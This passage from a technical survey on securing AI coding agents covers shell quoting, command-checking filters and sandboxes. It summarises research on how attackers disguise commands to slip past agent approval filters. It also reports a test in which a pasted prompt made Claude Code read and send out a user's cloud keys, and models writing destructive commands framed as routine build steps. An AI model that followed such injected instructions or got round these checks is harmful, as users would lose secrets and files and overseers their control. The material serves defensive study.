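A program can also keep the value out of the command and send it separately. In this version the shell code is fixed and the name arrives in an environment variable:

```
subprocess.run('cat -- "$name"', shell=True,
               env={**os.environ, "name": name})
```

The shell treats the value as data, but without the double quotes it would split the name at the space. The code copies `os.environ` because Python would otherwise replace the whole environment with the one new variable.

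The developer, not the model or an outsider, should choose the environment variable's name, because some variables change how programs behave. The Visual Studio Code flaw described earlier depended on a variable that Node.js reads.

GitHub workflows can use the same fix. Instead of pasting an issue's title into a shell script, a workflow can store the title in a variable and write `"$TITLE"` in the script, so that the shell treats the title as data.

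`ssh` passes on environment variables only if the server's configuration allows it, so standard input is more dependable for a remote machine:

```
printf '%s\n' "$name" |
  ssh host 'IFS= read -r name; cat -- "$name"'
```

The server's shell parses only the fixed text in single quotes and then reads the file name from its input. Setting `IFS` to nothing preserves spaces at the start and end of the name, and `-r` preserves backslashes. Linux permits newlines in file names, and this form would cut off such a name at the first newline.

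For longer text, many programs can read a file or standard input. `git commit -F message.txt` takes the commit message from a file, so an issue title with backticks in that message needs no escaping. These methods work only as long as nothing later parses the value as code, as `bash -c "$name"` would.

### Script files

A script file helps when the awkward part is the whole command. Suppose the model has correctly written

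```
cat -- 'it'\''s $(date).txt'
```

and a wrapper is about to put this between double quotes in another `bash -c`, which would run `date`. Instead, the harness can save the command as `show.sh` and send `bash show.sh` through the wrapper. That line contains no metacharacters, so any number of additional shells will leave it unchanged.

Temporary scripts restored the direct result for the same 448 pairs in QuoteBench. Li and colleagues had also tried this on 42 private tasks with three models:

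| Model | Direct | Through the wrapper | From a script |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 8 | 41 |
| Opus-4.8 | 40 | 7 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 30 | 9 | 30 |

The scripts rescued 87 commands. The 15 that had failed directly failed again, since a script preserves the model's mistakes along with everything else.

In these tests the experimenters' software wrote the file. If a model has to create the script with a shell command, it needs a correct heredoc or a correctly quoted `printf`, so it can still make a quoting mistake. A harness should therefore write the file itself or give the model a tool for it. The harness also has to pick an unused name and delete the file later. Li and colleagues note that agents often turn to a temporary script after a command fails, which takes extra steps and can leave files behind.

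*LLMs struggle with the shell, too* reports that agents stopped forgetting to rebuild a program when asked to put the steps in a script. But they kept going back to improvised commands, despite reminders in a configuration file and in the agent's long-term memory. Although this is one programmer's experience, it is another reason to let the harness create the script. The post also points out that a user who lets an agent run an interpreter has approved every script it runs afterwards, whatever the script contains.

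### Flags or JSON on the command line

Developers of command-line programs for agents can reduce quoting through how their programs accept data, but they disagree about the best form. Poehnelt, in *You Need to Rewrite Your CLI for AI Agents*, recommends a single JSON argument because it can match the structure of the service behind the program, and because separate flags can't easily express nested data.

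Microsoft's July 2026 comparison tested advice of this kind. All 25 runs with flags succeeded, compared with 20 of 25 with JSON. The flags expressed nested data by repeating `--service-name` to start each new service. With JSON, the models wrote 7 to 14 times as much output as with flags.

The experiment was somewhat favourable to flags. Its values, such as `us-east-1` and `db.internal`, contain nothing that a shell would interpret, so the agents had almost nothing to quote. A file name like the one in this section's example needs careful quoting after a flag as well:

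```
show --path 'it'\''s $(date).txt'
show --json '{"path": "it'\''s $(date).txt"}'
```

With JSON, even the simplest value brings double quotes into the command, and this is probably where most of the difference came from.

The JSON version also accepted its data only as a command-line argument. A program that reads JSON from a file or standard input would keep the structure without requiring the agent to quote the JSON for a shell, but Microsoft didn't test one. Poehnelt's own program can run as an MCP server, which receives JSON without a shell. The two positions therefore differ less than they seem to, because both allow for JSON that doesn't pass through a command line.

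### Tools for reading, searching and committing

A typed tool has a separate field for each value. To read the example file, the model can fill in one field:

```
{"path": "it's $(date).txt"}
```

The harness decodes the JSON and opens the file, and no shell parses the name. A commit tool can have a field for the message and send it to `git commit -F -`, which reads standard input. A search tool might run

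```
subprocess.run(["grep", "-F", "-e", text, "--", path])
```

`grep` interprets its search text as a regular expression by default, even when the text is passed in an argument vector. Without `-F`, the dot in a search for `$(date).txt` would match any character. The `-e` option lets the search text start with a dash.

Typed tools did worse than ordinary shell commands in the one small test of them in QuoteBench. Li and colleagues gave two models 18 private tasks that suited structured operations. The models succeeded in 25 of 36 attempts with typed tools and 35 of 36 with shell commands. Ten of the eleven typed-tool failures left the wrong final state, and one failed while it ran. The most common mistake was to copy into the file the markers that the benchmark puts around the requested text.

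Ordinary requests don't contain those markers, and the prompt for the typed tools asked the models to preserve every literal character, which may have encouraged the copying. So the test is poor evidence that typed tools are worse than a shell. But a model can put the wrong text in the right field, so a tool that writes files should let the agent check the result.

The code behind a typed tool can also be faulty. In Shi and colleagues' study of MCP servers, 43 of the 53 known vulnerabilities let untrusted input reach a sensitive operation. One was in a tool that converts web pages to Markdown. The tool checked only that the page's address wasn't empty, so an attacker could make it fetch pages from the server's own machine. The maintainers then restricted the tool to web addresses outside private networks, but a user pointed out that people could still get around the check.

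Poehnelt recommends treating input from an agent as untrusted even when no attacker is involved, because models produce plausible but wrong values. Poehnelt's program, which controls Google Workspace, rejects control characters and blocks file writes outside the current directory.

### Plain text instead of JSON

Some model providers also support free-form tools, which accept plain text instead of JSON. For the example file, the model would write the first of these lines instead of the second:

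```
cat -- 'it'\''s $(date).txt'
{"command": "cat -- 'it'\\''s $(date).txt'"}
```

A free-form tool removes the JSON layer, so the model no longer has to double the backslash. The shell still parses the command the same way.

That layer seems to cause little trouble for strong models. The closest evidence is the comparison of raw replies and native tool calls by Li and colleagues, with 4,368 commands of each kind from six models:

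| | Raw reply | Native tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid tool calls | 0 | 20 |
| Syntax and usage errors, GNU tools | 39 | 22 |
| Syntax and usage errors, macOS tools | 31 | 9 |

These models' native calls produced fewer syntax errors, which suggests that JSON escaping rarely caused these models problems. Nineteen of the 20 invalid calls had no usable argument, so those weren't escaping mistakes. But the tasks were short, and a free-form tool could be more useful when a model has to send a whole source file with hundreds of quotation marks and backslashes to escape.

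### Shells that the caller doesn't control

Only someone who controls the code that inserts data into a command can escape the data there. An agent's user can't change how a CI service builds its commands, and `ssh` always passes its command to the login shell on the server.

The best option is usually to send a command that means the same to every shell and put everything else in a file:

```
ssh host bash -s < show.sh
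```

The option `-s` tells Bash to read the script from standard input, so the script can't also read its data from there, as with the heredoc sent over `ssh` earlier. If the script needs standard input for data, the agent can copy the script to the server first and run it there.

An agent that doesn't know how many shells will parse its command can find out with a harmless test:

```
printf '%s\n' '$(date)'
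```

If the output is anything other than `$(date)`, another interpreter has probably changed the command on the way, and the agent can switch to a script.

### Correctly quoted commands from an attacker

None of these repairs stops prompt injection, because a command that the model writes on an attacker's instructions can be correctly quoted and will still run from an argument vector or a script.

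Typed tools reduce what a misled model can do. An agent that can only read files, search them and commit changes has no direct way to start a program of the attacker's choice. But Git runs scripts called hooks when it makes a commit. If the agent also has an editing tool that can write to Git's hooks folder, an attacker can have it write a hook there and then commit. The editing tool therefore has to restrict where it writes as well as avoid the shell. Most coding agents also need to build and test software, which means running code from the repository they have just edited.

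## Checking a command before it runs

Many harnesses check each command before they run it, in case the model made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions. A command filter allows the command, blocks it or refers it to the user. The table lists the main designs, from the one that understands least about a command to the one that can understand most:

| Design | Basis of the verdict |
|---|---|
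| Text patterns | whether the line matches a listed string |
| Tokenising | the separate words, after the filter has split the line and removed the quotes |
| Full parsing | which commands the line contains and how they are nested |
| Canonical rewriting | a standard form of the command, with wrappers and simple encodings removed |
| A model as judge | a language model's opinion |
| A person's approval | what the user sees on the screen and knows about the task |

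All of these checks have failed in practice. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026), a study of eight coding agents, counted 171 public advisories about bypassed shell approval between July 2025 and October 2026. Ten mainstream products accounted for 58 of them and the open-source agent OpenClaw for the other 113.

### The text as written and the command as run

These designs share a weakness. The filter judges the command as the model wrote it, but the shell removes quotes, fills in variables and runs substitutions before it starts a program. Consider this command:

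```
cat "$file"
```

A filter can identify the program in `cat $file`, but the file it reads depends on the variable's value when the shell runs the line. Expansion can also supply an option or the name of the program. An attacker therefore looks for a command that passes the filter but does something harmful after the shell expands it. The `rmdir` deletions described earlier came from the same difference between the written command and what the shell ran, although no attacker was involved.

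Anthropic's Claude Code had a flaw in its check for read-only commands. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), errors in how it parsed a shell variable and short options let an attacker bypass the check and execute arbitrary code. To do this reliably, the attacker had to get untrusted content into the model's context. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.93. *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 9.8 out of 10 on the older of two scales and 8.7 on the newer one.

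### GuardFall's survey of eleven agents

The security vendor Adversa AI tested eleven popular open-source agents for its June 2026 survey, *GuardFall*, and found ten exposed. It disguised commands in five general ways, using quotes, variables, command substitutions, encoded text and ordinary programs that become destructive with certain options.

| Design | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns matched against the raw text | Hermes, OpenCode, Goose | nearly every disguise worked, including 16 of 16 on OpenCode and 22 of 23 on Goose |
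| Tokenising | Cline (optional setting), Roo Code | 2 of 13 and 4 of 18 worked |
| No filter, only the user's approval | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | no protection once approval is automatic |
| A container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | no protection once the user turns the container off |
| A five-step evaluator | Continue | none of 21 ran without permission |

Adding patterns didn't help the first group. Hermes had 30 patterns and failed against all five kinds of disguise. Tokenising removes quotes before the comparison, so it defeats the simplest disguises, but the filter still can't detect which options make a harmless program destructive.

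An attack succeeds only if the model writes the command and the harness runs it without asking anyone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model in Adversa AI's live tests, refused destructive commands when asked for them directly but wrote them when they looked like routine project work, such as a step in a build file. The harness runs commands without asking when the user has turned on automatic approval or turned off the container, which is common in CI. With Aider, a configuration file in a downloaded repository can also make the agent run commands automatically.

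"Ten of eleven" sounds worse than it is, because only five of the ten had a filter to defeat. Adversa AI also sells security services and chose test cases it expected to work, so OpenCode's filter may stop other attacks even though it failed 16 out of 16 tests. The survey didn't cover closed-source products such as Cursor. Its explanation of the failures is still convincing, because anyone can check it by comparing a filter's code with the shell's published rules.

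### Where checkers and Bash disagree

Li measured the gap more directly by passing each test command through the vendor's unmodified checker and separately running it in Bash in an isolated container, where monitoring software recorded the programs that started and the files that changed. A case counted as an attack only if Bash did something the policy prohibited, so commands that merely looked dangerous didn't count.

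The policy for the results below allowed 18 programs for inspecting files and a few restricted Git, `find` and `sed` commands. ShellPlan, in the last row, is Li's own design.

| Checker | Attacks allowed, of 968 | Harmful uses of permitted programs allowed, of 55 | Read-only commands not allowed, of 161 | Other commands wrongly allowed, of 316 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roo Code | 45.9% | 74.5% | 2.5% | 12 |
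| Qwen Code | 43.3% | 85.5% | 1.9% | 53 |
| Cline | 42.7% | 80.0% | 0.0% | 219 |
| OpenCode | 9.3% | 74.5% | 2.5% | 48 |
| Gemini CLI | 4.2% | 74.5% | 3.7% | 39 |
| Continue | 2.5% | 16.4% | 11.2% | 18 |
| Codex | 2.1% | 70.9% | 23.0% | 2 |
| Mistral Vibe | 0.9% | 36.4% | 17.4% | 2 |
| ShellPlan | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 0 |

Cline's last two figures come from its standard check, which doesn't apply the same policy.

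Parsing makes a large difference to the figures in the first column. Roo Code and Cline, which work with tokens and patterns, allowed more than two fifths of the attacks. Five of the six products that build a syntax tree allowed less than a tenth. In the sixth, Qwen Code, a later step could override the parser's warnings.

However, a syntax tree can be wrong if its parser has a defect. Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI use the same open-source parsing library, so a defect in it could hide a second command from both tools.

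Parsing helped much less in the second column. Several programs for reading text can also write a file or start another program when given a suitable argument. The checker splits such a command into the same words as Bash does, but parsing doesn't reveal what the program will do with them. Mistral Vibe has special rules for 15 programs and still allowed 20 of the 55 cases. Claude Code had the same problem with `sed`, which has its own small language. According to OSV's *GHSA-7mv8-j34q-vp7q* (2025), an error in parsing that language let commands write to arbitrary files despite the read-only check.

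Li tested whether these gaps matter in complete products by having two models operate the eight agents. In seven of the agents, Li could set rules that should have prevented the test actions. The actions still succeeded in 32 of 33 trials with GPT-5.6-luna and 24 of 33 with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. In most of the unsuccessful DeepSeek trials, the model refused. The prompts asked for the test commands directly, so these trials show that the filters can fail but not how often an attacker would succeed.

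*ParseGap* is a preprint by a single author. Li reported the newly found flaws to the vendors on November 22, 2026, so later versions of the products may do better.

### Three OpenClaw flaws with one cause

Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, reviewed 470 advisories, 77 of which concern the component that decides whether a command may run. They examined three flaws in its allowlist that the developers fixed as separate bugs in February 2026:

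| What the filter got wrong | How the developers fixed it |
|---|---|
| It treated certain line breaks differently from the shell and missed a nested command | The analysis now fails if it finds such a line break |
| Its permanent approval of a program that bundles many small tools also covered the shell inside that program | The filter identifies the tool inside and saves no approval if it can't |
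| It knew the full names of forbidden options but not the abbreviations that the program accepts | The filter expands abbreviations and rejects unknown or ambiguous ones |

Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three flaws to the premise that a filter can identify a command from its text alone. The first flaw changed where the filter marked the end of a word or command, the second changed which program ran, and the third changed which options applied, so a developer who fixed one would have had no reason to suspect the other two.

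The repairs are also alike in that the new code stops when it can't interpret a command, whereas the old code let the command continue.

### Continue's five steps

Continue is the only agent in the GuardFall survey whose filter withstood the disguises. Adversa AI describes how its evaluator processes a command:

1. It splits the command into words and removes the quotes, so a quoted program name looks the same as an unquoted one.
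2. If a word contains a variable, the evaluator asks the user for permission, whatever the program.
3. It extracts the command inside each substitution and evaluates it separately. The whole command can't get a more permissive verdict than the part inside.
4. If a pipe leads to an interpreter such as Bash or Python, it asks for permission.
5. It compares the result with a list of destructive commands and blocks those regardless of the user's settings.

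In the second and fourth steps, the evaluator only has to recognise that it can't tell what the command will do. This is much easier than predicting every expansion, but `echo "$HOME"` and any harmless script piped to Python will also trigger a prompt.

In the live tests, Continue's default mode either blocked each of the 24 harmful commands or prompted the user before running it. With the command-line option `--auto`, which approves every command that would otherwise trigger a prompt, 18 of them ran or would have run. Continue still blocked the other six. The evaluator had classified all 24 as risky, so the weakness was in how the harness used that classification.

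Adversa AI calls the design sound but lists remaining gaps, including some substitutions inside quoted arguments and many destructive options. Li later found that Continue allowed nine of the 55 harmful uses of permitted programs. The project has since closed, and its maintainers have archived the code, so anyone who copies the design will have to maintain it themselves.

### A parser that accepts only plain commands

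Codex is stricter about syntax. Its parser accepts commands made of literal words, joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or a pipe, and returns an argument list for each command. The harness compares those lists with its rules. The parser returns no list for most other syntax, so an allow rule for a simple command can't approve it. One exception is a single command with a heredoc, from which Codex can still extract the program and its arguments.

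| Command | Does the parser accept it? |
|---|---|
| `date && echo done` | yes, as two commands |
| `echo 'The price is $5'` | yes |
| `echo "$HOME"` | no, because of the variable |
| `echo "$(date)"` | no, because of the substitution |
| `date > out.txt` | no, because of the redirection |
| `TZ=UTC date` | no, because of the variable assignment |

All six commands are practically harmless. The parser rejects the last four because their effects depend on more than a program and its literal arguments. Codex then has to ask the user or rely on its sandbox.

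Codex accepts so little of Bash that its parser and the shell have few ways to interpret a command differently. This helps explain why Codex allowed only 2.1% of the 968 attacks. The restriction also explains why Codex didn't automatically allow 23% of the harmless read-only commands. It doesn't stop a plain command whose program has a harmful option, and Codex allowed 39 of the 55 such cases.

### ShellPlan and the cost of removing the shell

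All of these agents check a command and then give the original text to a shell, which parses it again. ShellPlan avoids the second parsing:

1. It translates a limited part of Bash into a plan that lists the programs, their arguments and any redirections. It refuses everything outside that part.
2. It compares each program's options and number of arguments with a list of forms known to be harmless.
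3. It fills in variables and wildcards itself and checks the resulting arguments again.
4. It starts the programs from argument vectors, without a shell.

Li proves that no part of the original string reaches a shell. A second theorem limits which files the commands can write and which programs they can start, but it assumes that the listed programs behave as described. Li tested that assumption on the installed versions.

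The second step is essential. An earlier prototype without it allowed 32 of the 55 harmful uses of permitted programs, which was still fewer than most of the products allowed. The finished version allowed none of 4,174 attacks across six test sets. Li's reviews had found 14 security faults in two earlier versions, so the idea is sound but hard to implement correctly.

Li also compared ShellPlan with other filters in tasks carried out by ten models. No one was available to approve commands, so the harness refused any that a filter would have referred to the user.

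| Filter | Attacks that succeeded, of 90 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 100 | Median delay per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | none |
| Roo Code's | 56 | 84 | 2.1 ms |
| A language model as judge | 6 | 87 | 6.1 s |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.3 ms |

ShellPlan's low completion rate comes mainly from the weaker models. With ShellPlan, the six strongest models completed 56 of 60 ordinary tasks, while the other four completed 18 of 40, down from 33 without a filter. The test also put ShellPlan at some disadvantage, because 40 of the 100 ordinary tasks deliberately included requests for shell features it doesn't support.

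Recorded sessions better reflect everyday use. ShellPlan allowed 343 of 456 read-only steps from one collection, and its output matched Bash's exactly each time. It allowed none of the 108 steps from a second collection, because every command began with `cd`, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Across both collections, `cd` and `nl`, a program that numbers lines, caused nearly 90% of the refusals. Both gaps look fairly easy to close, although supporting `cd` requires tracking the current directory.

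### How CARE scores a command

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that estimates how risky a command is. The name stands for Canonicalization, Attribution, and Resolution Engine, after the filter's three stages.

In the first stage, the software rewrites the command in a standard form. It unwraps nested shell calls, simplifies quoting and decodes some encodings, without running anything. It also keeps the original text so that later checks can use both.

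In the second stage, it parses the result and gives it four scores between 0 and 1. The semantic score reflects what kind of program the command runs and with which options. The path score depends on which files the command reads or writes, so reading a system file counts for little and writing one counts for a lot. The pattern score comes from 139 rules, mostly taken from public catalogues of attacks, and the structure score from suspicious syntax. The total is

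```
0.3 × semantic + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure
```

CARE allows a command with a total score below 0.15, blocks one with 0.35 or more, and gives a warning for anything in between. For example, one command in the tests used a second shell to arrange for a program to run when the session ended. It scored 0.60 for semantics and zero for the rest, for a total of 0.18.

In the third stage, CARE blocks a command that raised a warning if the evidence is already strong, for example if the command touches a file with secrets. Otherwise a language model decides, as it did when it blocked the command that scored 0.18. CARE also has a static mode, which doesn't use the language model and blocks every command that raises a warning.

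In a test on 549 commands, CARE caught 167 of the 220 dangerous ones (75.91%) and wrongly blocked three of the 329 safe ones (0.91%). Its F1 score, which combines the share of dangerous commands caught with the share of blocks that were justified, was 85.64%. The static mode caught the same 167, wrongly blocked six safe commands and had an F1 score of 84.99%. A baseline with 22 text patterns blocked no safe commands but caught only 17.27% of the dangerous ones.

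The score would be worse in normal use, where far fewer than two in five commands are dangerous. Liu and colleagues give an example of 10,000 commands, 100 of which are dangerous. CARE would catch 76 of those, miss 24 and wrongly block about 90 of the 9,900 safe commands, so more than half of its blocks would be mistakes. The static mode would wrongly block about 180 safe commands.

Even those estimates may be optimistic. In three further tests, CARE wrongly blocked between 8.13% and 13.04% of safe commands. Those tests deliberately included safe commands that look dangerous, so the rate in ordinary work is probably between these results and the earlier ones.

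Liu and colleagues removed one part of the static analysis at a time. The F1 score fell most without the semantic score, from 84.99% to 58.31%, and by only 1.79 points without the parser and structure score. *ParseGap* also found that knowing what a program does mattered at least as much as parsing the line correctly.

### Harm that remained, and the model as judge

Liu and colleagues also had a language model write 600 commands for harmful tasks and ran them in a container. They counted a command as harmful if the filter let it through and it ran successfully:

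| Filter | Harmful commands that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74.83% |
| Text patterns | 72.67% |
| CARE with its judge | 52.50% |
| A language model alone | 51.33% |
| CARE in static mode | 37.33% |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's safety model | 26.33% |

CARE stopped fewer of these attacks with its judge than in static mode. By the paper's percentages, the judge released 92 commands that static mode would have blocked, and 91 more harmful commands succeeded. One likely reason is that the judge was Qwen3-Coder-30B, the same model that wrote the commands. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model may be less likely to flag commands phrased the way it would phrase them, but they didn't test a different judge.

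Granite Guardian let the fewest harmful commands through, but it wrongly blocked 45.90% of the safe commands in the main test, which would make an agent nearly useless.

The judge in *ParseGap* did much better, reducing successful attacks from 62 of 90 to 6. It was a larger model and faced different attacks, so the two studies don't contradict each other, but they do show that model judges vary widely in quality. The better judge also added six seconds per task. Since a judge reads the command as text, an attacker can try to influence its verdict with instructions written inside the command, a risk that Adversa AI mentions but didn't test.

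### A person's approval

The user has information that no filter in these studies had, most importantly what they asked the agent to do. But Adversa AI points out that the user often has less information than the agent about the files it has just read. Plandex makes reviewing commands harder by asking the user to approve a whole script at once.

An approval prompt also can't show a danger that lies outside the command. *Cursor Allowlist Bypass (CVE-2026-22708)*, by danusminimus, describes a flaw in Cursor where the user could approve a harmless-looking command without seeing that an earlier one had changed the environment in which it would run. Cursor's own guidance calls its allowlist "best-effort".

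People who keep seeing approval requests for harmless commands may stop reading them or turn on automatic approval, which was one of the two conditions for the GuardFall attacks. In the 60 recorded sessions that Li replayed, Continue would have asked about or refused 384 of 564 read-only steps, more than six per session, not counting commands that change files. Adversa AI says that Continue's `--auto` mode exists because its prompts are so frequent that unattended work would otherwise be impossible.

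A harness can prompt the user less often by returning the refusal to the model first. In the ten-model comparison, ShellPlan refused at least one command in 54 of the ordinary task runs. The agents rewrote the command in 38 of those runs and completed 36 of the 54 tasks without help. A model under an attacker's influence can also try again, but none of the 90 attacks got past ShellPlan.

### Rules for combining verdicts

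The first rule these failures suggest is that a filter should fail closed, which means that a command it can't parse should never run automatically. OpenClaw's developers adopted this rule in their repairs, and Codex applies it to most syntax beyond plain commands. But CARE blocks an unparsed command only if the text also contains signs of high risk.

The second rule is that no outer verdict should be looser than an inner one. If the verdicts in order of strictness are *allow*, *ask* and *block*, the verdict on a combined command should be the strictest among its parts:

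```
verdict(A && B) = strictest(verdict(A), verdict(B))
```

The same rule applies to a command inside a substitution and to successive checks of one command. Qwen Code broke this rule. Its first check parsed the command, detected nested substitutions and returned *ask*, but a user's rule that allowed the outer program then changed the verdict to *allow*. This mistake accounts for Qwen Code's 43.3% in the table.

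Codex had a related fault. It ran a command without its sandbox if every part of the command matched an allow rule, even when the user had chosen read-only mode. A user who allowed a harmless program therefore removed the protection that would have contained a harmful use of it. The sandbox alone prevented lasting file changes in all 55 of those cases, so approving a command should never weaken other safeguards.

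Third, a filter should preferably use a list of what it allows (an allowlist) rather than a list of what it forbids (a denylist). An incomplete allowlist causes an unnecessary prompt, but an incomplete denylist lets a harmful command run. With only a denylist, Cline let through eight of Adversa AI's 13 test commands, compared with two when it also had an allowlist. Li found a similar difference between a read-only policy and one that combined a broad allowlist with specific prohibitions. Under the broader policy, Gemini CLI allowed 22.3% of the 968 attacks, compared with 4.2% under the read-only policy, and OpenCode allowed 36.4%, compared with 9.3%. Part of the increase is legitimate, since the broader policy permits some actions that the read-only policy forbids.

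An allowlist has to be narrow to be useful. OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025) describes one in Claude Code that was so broad that an attacker could make the tool read a file and send its contents over the network without a confirmation prompt. The list should also specify permitted options and arguments, because a program's name isn't enough to tell what it can do.

Finally, developers should treat approval fatigue as a drawback and measure it. A filter that refers every command to the user would get a perfect score in a test that counts only attacks. Developers should therefore report the share of harmless commands a filter interrupts alongside the share of attacks it stops, as in Li's table.

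### Why the text can't settle every case

A filter can mistakenly allow a harmful command or block a harmless one. No filter that checks only the text of commands can avoid both mistakes for every command.

The effect of a command depends on the state of the machine. `make test` runs whatever the project's build file specifies, so the same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another. A filter could read the build file, but that file may start a script, which may load a package, and any of these may change between the check and the run. ShellPlan's second theorem excludes `npm` and `pytest` because both run code from the project.

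There would still be a mathematical limit if the filter knew everything about the machine. Suppose a filter could always tell whether a script will ever run `date`. For any program `P`, somebody could then ask it about this script:

```
P; date
```

Bash runs `date` only if `P` finishes. The filter could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this. The proof assumes unlimited memory, which real computers don't have, but checking every possible state of a real machine isn't feasible. A filter can avoid the problem by rejecting scripts it can't classify, but it will then reject some harmless ones.

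Some commands are dangerous only in combination. An agent might download a file, make it executable and run it in three separate calls, each of which is common in normal work. CARE examines each command alone and doesn't try to detect such sequences.

Whether a command is harmful can also depend on what the user wanted. The same command that correctly deletes a folder at the user's request would be harmful if the user hadn't asked for it. CARE doesn't take the user's request or the conversation as input. A judge that read both could distinguish these cases more often, but the conversation may also contain the attacker's text.

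## Limiting what a command can reach

Containment limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. The harness or the user sets the limits before the command runs, and the operating system blocks access to everything else, however the model wrote the command. A filter checks the command's text before it runs, when the file that `cat "$file"` will open may not be known. Containment applies when `cat` runs and requests a specific file from the kernel, the core of the operating system.

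The sandbox's limits also apply to every process that the command starts, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code. A second shell inside the command therefore gains no extra access, and the sandbox can limit the damage from an unnoticed quoting mistake. It doesn't prevent actions that are within the limits but that the user didn't want.

### Five kinds of boundary

| Boundary | What it can block | Main cost | Strength |
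|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | files that the account has no permission to use | the account needs access to the project and its tools | depends on the permissions on the machine |
| Kernel sandbox on macOS or Linux | chosen files, system calls and network connections | some programs fail | good, but commands share the host's kernel |
| Restricted token on Windows | writes outside chosen folders | new permissions on the user's real folders | good for files, none for the network |
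| Container | host files and processes, except folders the user shares | a separate set of tools | good, but also shares the host's kernel |
| Virtual machine | the same as a container | memory and start-up time | the strongest, with its own kernel |

Running commands under a separate account is the oldest method. An account that can't open the user's home directory can't read the keys there, but it often can't read the user's compilers and settings either. By default, one Windows user can't read another's profile folder, so OpenAI's setup program for Codex gives its sandbox accounts read access to the real user's profile, according to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. This access lets ordinary work succeed, but it means the separate account does little to keep secrets from the agent.

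On macOS, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all use Seatbelt. The harness supplies a profile of permitted files and operations, and the kernel applies it to the command and its child processes. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) explains why Cursor chose Seatbelt even though Apple deprecated it in 2016. Virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory, and containers would have limited agents to Linux programs. Apple's newer App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run.

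Linux provides separate mechanisms for limiting a command. Seccomp blocks chosen system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel, and Landlock restricts access to files. Seccomp can't easily filter by file path, so it is poorly suited to protecting one folder and not another. Cursor uses both. Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap, which starts a command with its own view of the file system and its own network, with no outside connection.

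These sandboxes start quickly, but some programs don't work in them. Anthropic lists Docker and the file-watching program watchman as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, bubblewrap fails until an administrator changes a default security policy.

### Restricted tokens on Windows

Windows records a process's identity and rights in a token. If the token is write-restricted, Windows allows a write only if both the user and at least one identity on a list in the token have permission. OpenAI created an identity just for this list. It can write to the workspace, the folder in which the agent works, but not to the subfolders `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`. The list also includes Everyone, a built-in Windows group, so a command can still write to any folder that everyone can write to.

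The token doesn't restrict the network. Wiesen's first version set environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address and made Git's `ssh` connections fail, but a program could ignore the variables and connect directly. Windows Firewall can block a particular user account but not a particular token. The current version therefore runs each command under one of two dedicated accounts, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. Setting this up requires administrator rights. OpenAI also offers a fallback that runs commands under the user's own account, so it can't use that firewall rule.

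Wiesen considered three existing Windows features first. AppContainer suits applications whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent's needs aren't. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine without the user's own tools, and Windows Home doesn't include it. Integrity levels, which rank processes by trust, would have opened the workspace to every low-trust process on the machine.

### Containers and virtual machines

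A container has its own files and processes but uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes stronger isolation, in which each agent runs in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. To escape the virtual machine, a program has to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how the company uses several of these boundaries. Code from its chat service runs on Anthropic's servers in gVisor, a hardened container system. Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Cowork's users choose which folders to share and can make a folder read-only or prevent deletions in it. Few of them can judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic didn't want their safety to depend on approval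 prompts.

At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and left only code execution inside. The isolation also keeps out the monitoring software that companies install to detect attacks, and Anthropic's substitute, an export of event logs, isn't live.

Anthropic writes that the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp have all been dependable, but a network proxy it wrote itself failed. Willison (2026) complains in *How we contain Claude across products* that companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly enough for others to know how far to trust them, so a detailed account like this is useful.

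### A deletion and a stolen credential

Suppose an agent on Windows works in `F:\app` and writes the February deletion command, in which a misplaced backslash makes `rmdir` start at the root of the drive. If a sandbox limits writes to the workspace, Windows blocks the deletion of the other folders on F:. When `rmdir` reaches `F:\app`, it deletes most of the contents. Codex keeps `.git` read-only, so the project's committed history should survive. The `qa,comma` deletion described earlier may have been a case of this.

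In a test that Anthropic ran in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the file containing the employee's Amazon cloud keys, encode the contents and send them to an outside server. Claude followed these instructions in 24 of 25 runs. Because they came from the user, a check for hidden instructions in files or web pages would have found nothing.

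| Limits | Deletion from the root | Command that sends a credential |
|---|---|---|
| none | can empty the drive | reads the key and sends it |
| writes only | empties most of the workspace | reads the key and sends it |
| writes and reads | empties most of the workspace | can't open the file, but can send any secret stored in the workspace |
| network only | can empty the drive | reads the key but can't send it to the attacker's server |
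| files and network, with secrets kept outside | empties most of the workspace | has no key to read |

Limiting only where a command can write doesn't protect a secret key, because the command can still read the key and send it over the network. Limiting only network access is better, but the command can still add a line to the user's shell startup file, and that line will run without any limits the next time the user opens a terminal. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues for this reason that a sandbox needs both kinds of limit.

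Even if the key can't leave the machine directly, the command can print it. The harness then returns the output to the model, which may pass the key to a tool that runs outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, for example, the sandbox's list of permitted domains doesn't apply to the web-fetching tool.

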